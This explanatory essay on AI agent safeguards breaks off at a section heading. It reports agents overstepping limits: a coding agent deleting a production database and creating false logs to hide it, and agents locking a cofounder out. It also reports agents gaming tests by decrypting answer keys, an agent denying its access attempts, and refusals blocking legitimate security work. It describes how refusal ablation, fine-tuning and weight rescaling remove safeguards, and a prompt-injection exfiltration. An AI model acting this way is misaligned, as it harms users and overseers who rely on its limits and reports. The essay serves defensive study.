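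Researchers usually measure the work of removing a safeguard in training steps. In one step, the training software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier safety training had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

### Training against simulated attacks

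Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which rehearses the attack during training. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training software fine-tunes a copy of it on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful ability the copy has gained. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will gain less. To protect knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, the researchers ran this cycle 750 times. Each cycle tries to reduce a total with two parts:

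total = *a* × harm after a simulated attack + *b* × damage to ordinary ability

The constants *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. The second part is needed because without it a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured harm. Rewarding large errors on harmful text taught the model to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. When the researchers instead rewarded uncertainty about the next word, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any step.

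Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured harmful knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on topics close to weapons development, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average | Best rival defence after attack |
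|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Some attacks got through, especially those that trained only a small set of added weights or used learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) that weren't used in TAR's training. Two later studies that O'Brien and colleagues cite found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

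In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the structure in a model that an attacker could use to restore harmful behaviour. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model to be worse at predicting harmful answers while preserving its performance on harmless text. It also pushes the model's internal activity for harmful text towards random noise at every layer, so that later training has less to recover.

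The researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by training it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier scored how harmful its answers were. The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attack and 0.72–0.74 after training on 10,000 examples, while the RepNoise version scored 0.12–0.13 after the same training. Extra training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, which suggests that a developer can't get tamper resistance just by adding more ordinary safety training.

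### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it damage the whole model. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the model's error fastest. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples point in opposite directions. An attacker who trains the model to give better harmful answers therefore also makes its answers to everything else worse.

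The training objective has three parts. The first lowers the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The second makes the model worse at harmful answers from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The third trains the model to refuse, which also helps keep its ordinary abilities intact.

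Wang and colleagues applied SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples, and then attacked the models using different learning rates and amounts of harmful data. Weak attacks left the models with low harmfulness scores, and strong ones made them collapse. Honest users could still fine-tune the models for tasks such as sorting news articles or solving maths problems.

### Attacks that don't train the model

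SEAM's trap works only if someone follows a gradient. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, published in May, tested what happens when nobody does. They used refusal ablation and prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement for it to continue. Neither needs any fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three collections of harmful requests:

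| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusals | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusals | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusals | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
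| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM resisted ablation only slightly better than ordinary refusals did. TAR resisted it better, but it is unclear by how much, because in another table in the same paper, ablation succeeded against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench.

The ablation figures also somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. With only the version that did best on a separate set of requests, ablation still worked against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but against TAR only 6% and 30% of the time. With ten such versions, ablation reached an average of 85% of the full success rate, so an attacker doesn't need an exhaustive search.

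Both defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model something harmful. Kuo and colleagues argue that the model has already learned much of the harmful material in pretraining, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

The proposed fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates ablation during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. At each training step, ART finds the layer where ablation would do the most to restore harmful answers and makes a copy of the model with that layer ablated. It measures how well the copy produces harmful text, then changes the original weights to make the copy worse at it. Another part of the training preserves refusals in the unablated model.

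On a small Gemma model, ART cut ablation's success on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. It also increased the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0% to 11%, which would be a nuisance in an agent that handles routine work. On the larger Llama model, the researchers compared ART with TAR and combined the two:

| Safeguard | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 99.0% |
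| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, which it doesn't simulate during training. Even against the combination, ablation produced a harmful answer about two-thirds of the time. TAR's 83% is also far above the 26% in the previous experiment, which used the same collection of requests, so TAR's resistance to ablation seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

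### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't output information it never learned, even if someone removes all its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

They filtered the data in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the remaining documents to exclude. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

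The researchers also tried a stricter filter that dropped every document the word search had flagged. This removed some harmless biology, but they saw no loss of general ability on standard tests. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on one form of the WMDP biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked each model by training it on the papers themselves, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this better than models with any of the defences added after pretraining, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model for its own paperwork is therefore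 less likely to undo the filtering by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, but this worked no better than leaving facts out. The models often scored higher on the threat questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering is much less effective against behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. An agent doesn't need rare facts to delete a database or write a phishing email, so filtering is unlikely to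 prevent either.

Hacking is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a developer can filter out knowledge of cyberattacks without also losing the closely related knowledge of defence. They also mention a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they take this as a sign that the details of the filter matter. The *Deep Ignorance* models are even weaker evidence about current agents, because they were small and were not trained to follow instructions or use tools.

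### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argued that an attacker may not need long to teach a model a subject, even if its weights contain nothing about it. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise, which relies on removing information.

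The argument is about certification, a guarantee that every attack of a given kind will need at least a certain number of steps. The simplest counterexample is a model that multiplies its input *x* by a single weight *w*. The developer releases it with *w* = 0, so it always outputs zero, which gives no information about the right answer. Suppose the right answer is always *x*, which is either 1 or −1. A single training step of the right size changes *w* from 0 to 1, and the model is then always correct. The model was already set up to learn the task in one step, even though its weight contained no information about the task.

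A developer can store the same behaviour in different weights, and the choice affects how quickly fine-tuning changes that behaviour. Consider a model whose output is *u* × *v* × *x*. Setting *u* = 2 and *v* = 2 gives the same outputs as setting *u* = 4 and *v* = 1, because the product is 4 in both cases. But fine-tuning adjusts *u* and *v* separately, and for a small step the output changes in proportion to *u*² + *v*². That sum is 8 in the first case and 17 in the second, so the second model's output changes about twice as much for the same step size. Parts of a language model, which has far more weights, have the same property. Anyone with the weights can rescale them to speed up or slow down later training without changing the model's answers.

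Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned a strictly filtered model and an unfiltered one on the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with and without rescaling, and repeated each attack three times:

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
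| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling alone made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. It also let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling takes one pass over the affected weights and needs no extra data, so if a developer arranges the weights to slow training, an attacker can undo this about as easily as the developer did it. In a separate experiment on a small model that had unlearned a task, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, though this was a single run.

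Rosati and colleagues at one point call the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the models store their weights, but their own results give reason for more caution. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although with three runs each that gap could be chance. Their attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues used. Rosati and colleagues conclude more narrowly that removing information can be useful but can't certify resistance without some limit on how fast an attack can proceed. A developer that filters its data can reasonably claim that its model knows less, but it needs separate evidence to claim how long relearning will take.

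### Reading a claim about durability

A step count means little until you convert it into time and money. The 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. The table assumes a rental price of $3 per processor-hour and the same speed throughout:

| Steps survived | Time on two processors | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
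| 500 | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 3,000 | 5 hours | $31 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $102 |

An attacker may therefore need only an afternoon and tens of dollars to remove a defence that survives thousands of training steps on a model of this size. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their 10,000 steps are "not a very large amount". Larger models cost more to train, and batch sizes vary, so step counts from different papers aren't directly comparable.

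Good training material may be the larger expense. Building the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect suitable data. This expense applies when the attacker has to restore missing knowledge. Someone who only wants to remove refusals needs much less data, or none if ablation works.

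Which attacks testers try matters as much as how long each one runs, because an attacker can choose whichever removes the safeguard most easily. SEAM may survive a long course of fine-tuning, but ablation gets past it without any training. TAR's 26 attacks varied the data, learning rate, batch size and training method, which makes the result more informative than a single long run, but all of them were fine-tuning attacks. Testers should also adapt their attacks to the defence, as a real attacker would. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that defences built in before release may share a weakness against attackers who adapt. Kuo and colleagues found that fine-tuning succeeded 57–76% of the time against four defences that included RepNoise and SEAM, compared with 77% against ordinary refusals.

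It is also easy to make a safeguard harder to remove by making the model worse. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, the ordinary Llama model scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the SEAM version scored 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%. Many operators would choose another model rather than run an agent that had lost about 20 points.

Rosati and colleagues' work on RepNoise adds two requirements that a list of attack results may not cover. A defence should work against harmful examples that the developer didn't train on, since attackers will choose their own, and it should still let honest users fine-tune the model. The second requirement is difficult for a defence like SEAM to meet, because a security company training a model to recognise malware might use examples much like an attacker's.

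### When a tool supplies the missing knowledge

An agent can use facts that its model never learned. If a search tool finds a page with the answer, the model only needs to understand that page.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial for anyone with it. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The test didn't involve a live search, so it didn't measure whether an agent could find the right paper, judge whether to trust it and combine it with others.

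Circuit breaking made models worse at using biological threat information even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked. This is probably because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied the information the filter had removed.

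The danger may be smaller than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a model adds little when a person could find the information with a simple search. That argument is convincing for a single fact on a public page, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds, which is much of the reason for using an agent.

An operator can also accidentally restore missing knowledge by connecting the agent to a journal subscription, a folder of old research or a database. A test of the model alone won't detect this, so the operator has to test the agent with the tools and documents it will have when deployed.

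The same property can be useful when a provider keeps control of the weights and the tools. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter sensitive biology out of a model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. A vaccine researcher's agent could then look up what it needs, while the same model would have much less of this information in sessions without database access. This arrangement restricts only people who have to use the provider's service, because an attacker with an open-weight model can connect their own database.

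## Deciding whether a safeguard belongs in training, in the harness or outside both

Someone placing a safeguard in an agent can choose its location by answering five questions, in this order:

1. Can code apply the rule by looking at actions, or does the rule need a judgement of intent?
2. Who is the adversary, and what can they edit?
3. How much harm would a single miss do?
4. How soon will the rule have to change?
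5. Who bears the cost when the safeguard refuses something legitimate?

Code can enforce a rule about actions, such as "Never delete the customer database", because every tool call passes through the harness and every file and network request passes through the operating system. A rule about intent, such as "Never help someone who means harm", needs a model to judge it, because an attacker and a defender may send the same request. That model can be the agent's own or a second one that acts as a filter. Even a model with good judgment can miss harmful intent when someone divides the work among several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that got past safeguards by dividing its campaign among sub-agents.

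Once designers identify the adversary, they can rule out every location that adversary can edit. If the agent itself might cause the harm, the check has to be somewhere the agent can't edit.

Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. If a safeguard misses 1% of harmful actions and an agent attempts 200 of them a year, about two get through. That is tolerable if someone can undo each one by spending an hour restoring files, but not if either destroys a company's only copy of its records. In that case, the company needs a limit that makes the action impossible or a backup that makes it reversible.

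An administrator can change a harness rule in minutes, and a provider can change a filter on its own servers without any action by customers. Changing a trained behaviour usually means training and testing a new version of the model. Soon after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic promised to make a hidden safeguard in the model visible, as GonioAI's *Anthropic reverses hidden Fable 5 safeguard that quietly throttled AI research* (2026) reported. A policy that might draw objections so quickly should be somewhere easy to change. But being easy to change also makes a rule easier to weaken, which is a disadvantage if the rule should never change.

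An operator can correct its own rule if it blocks legitimate work, but a customer usually can't correct a provider's safeguard. A refusal that applies to every customer is therefore easiest to justify when it prevents severe harm to other people.

For the four safeguards discussed below, the answers lead to these placements:

| Safeguard | Can code check the action? | Whom it must stop | Main location | Backup |
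|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sending credentials out | Yes, by restricting files and network access | Outsiders, and users they deceive | Environment | Harness filter and trained caution |
| Not deleting a production database | Yes, by restricting database permissions | The agent, or a careless user | Environment | Copies the agent can't reach, and approval of risky changes |
| Not helping with a biological weapon | No | Malicious users and operators | Training and the hosted service | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
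| Asking when instructions are ambiguous | No | Nobody | Training | A harness pause before costly actions |

### Not sending credentials out

Trained caution is a poor main safeguard for credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts). In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a user was tricked into telling Claude to send credentials out, and Claude nearly always did. Keeping credentials where the agent can't read them is safer. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a token with narrower powers that lasts for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's credentials.

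Leaving credentials on the agent's machine and relying on a network rule gives weaker protection. Krebs on Security (2026) describes servers running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that anyone could reach from the internet. A cursory search found hundreds. An intruder could read the agent's complete configuration file, including every credential it used, and send data out through services the agent already worked with, which would look like normal traffic to a monitoring system.

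An environment limit also does little harm when it wrongly blocks a legitimate task, because the operator can issue the agent a key that works only for that task. But the operator has to review the limits whenever somebody connects a new service.

Limits outside the model can fail too. In the Cowork attack that sent a user's files out through Anthropic's own approved address, the network check worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function available there. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account whose key the agent had.

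Anthropic's repaired check requires the session's own token and blocks requests that would make the company's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Other approved services may have the same weakness if they accept uploads from many customers, as shared drives and code-hosting sites do. An operator should check whether a stranger could receive data through each service, even if a trustworthy company runs it.

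Anthropic had written the component that failed, a proxy that relays network traffic. The isolation software underneath it had withstood skilled attackers for years before anyone used it for agents, and it did not fail in this attack. That is a reason to build a boundary from established parts where possible. The attack would have failed if Claude had ignored the hidden instruction, which is a reason to keep trained caution as a backup.

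### Not deleting a production database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database during a public test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a code freeze, which is an explicit instruction to change nothing. *Don't Let Your Corporate Agentic Brain Be The Next Honey Pot* (serendb, 2026) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and adds that the agent created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion.

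A person watching the agent may not be able to intervene in time. *Giáo sư mất cả năm giáo án*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, mentions a case in which Claude deleted a company's database in about nine seconds after running into a technical obstacle.

The database's own permissions should therefore block the deletion. The operator can give the agent an account that can read the data but not delete it. Anthropic notes that people can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. An engineer who needs to delete a table can use their own account, so a wrongful refusal delays them by a few minutes.

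After another agent deleted a company's car rental records, an expert in Security Magazine called for a "mediation layer" that checks whether a command is safe before it reaches live systems. This layer would help, but only with commands that pass through it. Limits on the agent's database account apply however the agent connects. Both safeguards fail if the agent finds an administrator's credential, which is another reason to keep credentials out of its reach.

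A disputed incident at Amazon supports the same placement. Ng and colleagues cite reports that engineers let Amazon's Kiro agent try to delete and recreate part of a cost-tracking service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI. On either account, the agent had permissions it shouldn't have had.

The operator also needs copies of the data that the agent can't reach. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct a page number in a citation in his teaching materials. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted his lecture notes and a course outline. Kiến Thức reports that he recovered everything from Dropbox. A backup greatly reduces the harm from a mistake, though it doesn't make one less likely. The harness can require approval for changes that a backup can't reverse, and this works better if users rarely see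 such prompts.

### Not helping with a biological weapon

Code can't reliably distinguish the actions of someone making a biological weapon from those of a vaccine researcher, since both may use an agent to find papers and plan experiments. The weapon-maker may also be the operator, who can delete any check in the harness, and failing to stop even one weapon-maker could contribute to many deaths. For a hosted model, safeguards against helping to make these weapons therefore belong in training and on the provider's servers, where neither users nor operators can edit them.

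Training and hosted filters make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The provider can update a filter quickly when someone finds a way around it, and can use account records to link requests that look harmless separately. A trained refusal may stop a request that the filter doesn't recognise, and it remains part of the model when other companies host it.

The operator of an open-weight model can remove both trained refusals and filters, so the developer's best remaining option is to leave dangerous information out of the training data. Suppliers can add protection that no change to the agent would remove by checking who is ordering dangerous materials.

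Wrongful refusals hinder legitimate biologists, who can't correct them. The possible harm from misuse is severe enough to justify some wrongful refusals, but a provider can reduce them by giving verified researchers wider access.

### Asking when instructions are ambiguous

Training is the best place for a safeguard that makes the agent ask about ambiguous instructions, because no list of actions can define ambiguity. Whether "clean up this folder" includes last year's contracts depends on what the user meant, and the agent has to recognize when the instruction leaves that unclear. The safeguard doesn't have to withstand an adversary, and a wrong guess usually does little harm if other limits prevent irreversible actions. Needless questions waste the user's time, so developers also have to train the model not to ask too many.

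Some instructions to ask the user are rules about actions. "Confirm before deleting any email" applies whether or not the request is ambiguous, so code can enforce it. AI Digests' *OpenClaw Wiped a Security Researcher's Inbox After She Told It No* (2026) describes an agent whose instruction to confirm before acting existed only as text. The agent lost the instruction when it compressed its memory, and its user, a researcher named Yue, had to run to a computer to regain control. An approval step in the harness's code would have survived the compression.

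When several agents work together, the harness also has to get an agent's question to a person. The dating service Keeper used Claude to work on its matching software. According to Keeper's chief executive, a review agent said that a human should decide what to do about members' skin-tone preferences, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports this account, which is contested. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages work, and the published timeline is a summary by Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which the chief executive had told to look for sabotage. If the timeline is accurate, the review agent's warning had no effect because nothing paused the agent fixing the code. A harness could hold a change whenever any agent reports that a person should decide.

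### The case for a contract enforced by the harness

Ng and colleagues argue that agent safety should be a "runtime contract", a set of conditions that the harness enforces while the agent works, regardless of how the model was trained. They count sandboxes as part of the harness, so their argument also covers many environment limits.

Part of the contract blocks dangerous actions with permission rules, filters and sandboxes. The rest requires proof before the harness accepts a task as finished. If a coding agent reports that its repair works, for example, the harness reruns the developer's tests. If an agent drafts an email that cites court cases, the harness looks up each case. Ng and colleagues call the results of these checks hard evidence because they don't rely on the model's own account. A model's explanation of its reasoning is only soft evidence.

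The harness also keeps a record of every event, such as a tool call or a file change. To reveal tampering, it stores each event with a hash, a short code computed from that event and the previous hash:

hash of event *i* = *H*(event *i*, hash of event *i* − 1)

If someone changes one event, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. An operator who controls the whole record could still recompute every hash, so an outsider who doesn't trust the operator needs a copy of the latest hash from another source.

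The main argument for putting a safeguard in the harness is that its failures should be easier to notice and fix. Training rewards a model according to a learned estimate of what people want. The model can score well on that estimate without doing what they want, and nobody may notice. A permission rule is explicit, so Ng and colleagues expect engineers to see its failures and fix them within hours. A list of permitted tools also works in situations that the training data didn't cover.

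They support this with a survey of 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, and classify each by the harness layer that could have prevented or reduced the harm. They also list 31 undisputed cases in which a model reported success although its work was wrong, incomplete or harmful. Only two of the 12 agent systems they examined had documentation of anything like a check of evidence before accepting finished work.

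The survey is good evidence that operators neglect harness checks that could help. It can't show that training matters less, because a harmful request that a model refuses rarely becomes an incident. Ng and colleagues also relied on their own judgment of what would have prevented each failure. They estimate from paper titles that three leading conferences have 8 to 12 times as many papers on training as on deployment, but this measures researchers' attention, not which approach works better.

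A more recent case fits their argument. NewCore, which sells security for agents, says that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the agents obtained no data, and Grok Bot denied what it had done. If NewCore's account is right, the instructions didn't stop the agent and its own report was unreliable, but the limits on access protected the data.

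### The case for training

Code can enforce only the rules that somebody has thought of, and capable models find routes that nobody considered. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Material from AI Engineer's 2026 World's Fair conference describes an agent that planned to remove an obstacle and recruited a person to do it. A check on the agent's own tool calls could miss that, because the person took the final action. Better training could make a model less likely to try such routes.

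Harnesses also get replaced, which removes their checks but leaves the model's refusals in place. A malicious operator can delete the contract, so it mainly protects operators from other people and from their own agents.

Supporters of the contract can reply that the models in these examples misbehaved even though Anthropic had trained them. Claude couldn't have used the answer key if it had been out of reach. AI Engineer also accepts that an independent control can stop a bad plan, and objects only to treating such controls as sufficient. Models also get replaced, and fine-tuning can weaken their safety training. Ng and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on about ten harmless examples weakened it by more than 30%.

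The best evidence for putting safeguards in training comes from Trajectory Labs' test, in which hidden instructions almost never succeeded against recent Claude models even with the harness's checks off. Most of the protection against those attacks therefore seems to have come from the models themselves.

The harness's evidence checks also have gaps. Anthropic points out that if a hidden instruction gets an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request, so it is accurate and complete but doesn't show the attack. Checks on finished work can also be too narrow. Ng and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of plausible code repairs failed when researchers ran more of the developer's tests than just those changed for the repair.

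Ng and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of safeguards, and some of the harness filters they favour are trained models. Their claim that safeguards should be "part of the system and not the model" is convincing for preventing credential leaks and database deletions, because an honest operator wants those rules and code can express them. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because the operator may be the adversary.

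### What refusals cost defenders

Attackers and defenders often need the same help with computer security, so refusals can block legitimate work. Refusals forced Hugging Face to use the open-weight model GLM 5.2 to analyse its logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), by Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng, reports that using GLM 5.2 had the further advantage of keeping the logs and the credentials in them on Hugging Face's own machines. Ng still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

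His own team later asked two agents for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he helped create. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, listed possible attacks and then refused to go further. In Claude Code, Fable 5's safeguards flagged the request, and the agent proposed switching to a less capable model. The team instead ran two open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, in OpenWorker itself.

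In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), Andrew Ng concludes that both open models and open harnesses make software safer. His example supports the claim about models better than the one about harnesses. The team changed the model and the harness at the same time, and the closed models would probably have refused in OpenWorker too, because trained refusals and hosted filters work with any harness. Ng also has a stake in OpenWorker's success.

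Where a refusal is implemented affects who can correct it. Fable 5's switch to a weaker model appears to come from Anthropic's hosted classifiers. A provider can relax a hosted filter for one verified customer, but relaxing a trained refusal generally requires a separate version of the model. Most restrictions on security work therefore fit better in the hosted service than in training, because the requests they block are often legitimate.

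A refusal that depends on wording may also give little protection. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic about experts who gave Fable deliberately insecure code. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they then took some further steps by hand. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told the magazine that the model was working as intended for defence. Still, an attacker can keep rewording a refused request, and a defender who chooses the wrong wording loses help.

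### The agents that locked out a cofounder

In November 2026, Simeon Campos reported that a swarm of AI agents had locked his cofounder out of the company's AI system. The lockout lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026).

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, Campos (writing as simeon_c, 2026) blames guardrails against misuse. He argues that training a model to withstand every attempt at manipulation makes it "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject, so it may act against a legitimate user. He suspects that hosted filters also contribute, because they can end an agent's session. He proposes removing most cybersecurity safeguards, both trained and hosted. For biological risks, he would keep the filters and remove the trained refusals. He accepts that unskilled attackers would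 gain more access to hacking tools, but expects defensive tools to spread faster among companies too.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and Campos proposes ways to test it. Researchers could give models prompts ranging from requests close to hacking to clearly unrelated ones, and measure how often the models act against the user. They could also compare models with different combinations of trained safeguards and filters. Without such results, other explanations remain plausible, such as that the agents misread the situation or repeated one another's mistake. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model.

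Campos also suggests that developers estimate what share of serious cyberattacks use closed models. If it is above half, he would remove the trained cybersecurity safeguards. But that figure would count only the attacks that safeguards failed to stop, so it couldn't show how many more there would be without them.

hadad, writing four days after Campos, doesn't dispute that the lockout happened but disagrees about the remedy. hadad would keep refusals and restrict their form: the agent should stop and tell the user, and leave any further step, such as closing an account, to the provider. An agent that punishes users is also a tool for attackers, who could plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. Criminals could avoid the punishment by running their agents on isolated machines, so most of the burden would fall on honest users.

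On the present evidence, passive refusals are a better answer to the lockout than removing trained safeguards, especially for biological weapons. Campos's plan would leave the hosted filter as the main barrier against them, and a single miss could be catastrophic. An operator can also use permissions to prevent lockouts without establishing what caused this one. Agents that can't change passwords, access rights or one another's stored instructions can still refuse a task, but they have far fewer ways to act against the person who assigned it.

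## Checking that safeguards still hold after the model or the harness changes

A safeguard that works for one model in one harness can fail when either changes. Such changes are common, because providers update their models, operators switch to cheaper ones, and some agents now rewrite their own harnesses. A safety test result therefore applies to the model and harness that were tested together, and may not hold for any other combination.

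In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that models that refuse harmful requests in chat often attempt them as browser agents. They tested models in both settings using BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks they had put together. The gap between the two settings was among the widest for GPT-4o and was narrowest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. After people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and the o1-preview agent attempted 63.

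Those models are long out of date, but some newer ones have the same problem. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside harnesses built for scientific research. One harness, DrugAgent, raised a model's compliance with openly harmful requests from 2% to 72%. Other harnesses made little difference or lowered compliance. When an automated attacker kept rewording its requests, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of them without a harness and 38–60% inside an agent harness.

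How much a harness matters also depends on the model, as *Harness Matters* (2026) found for web agents. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, weaker models often caused harm whatever the harness, while a stronger model might cause harm on a task in one harness but not in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that whether a harness increased or decreased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions, varied unpredictably from model to model.

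### The same models in three harnesses

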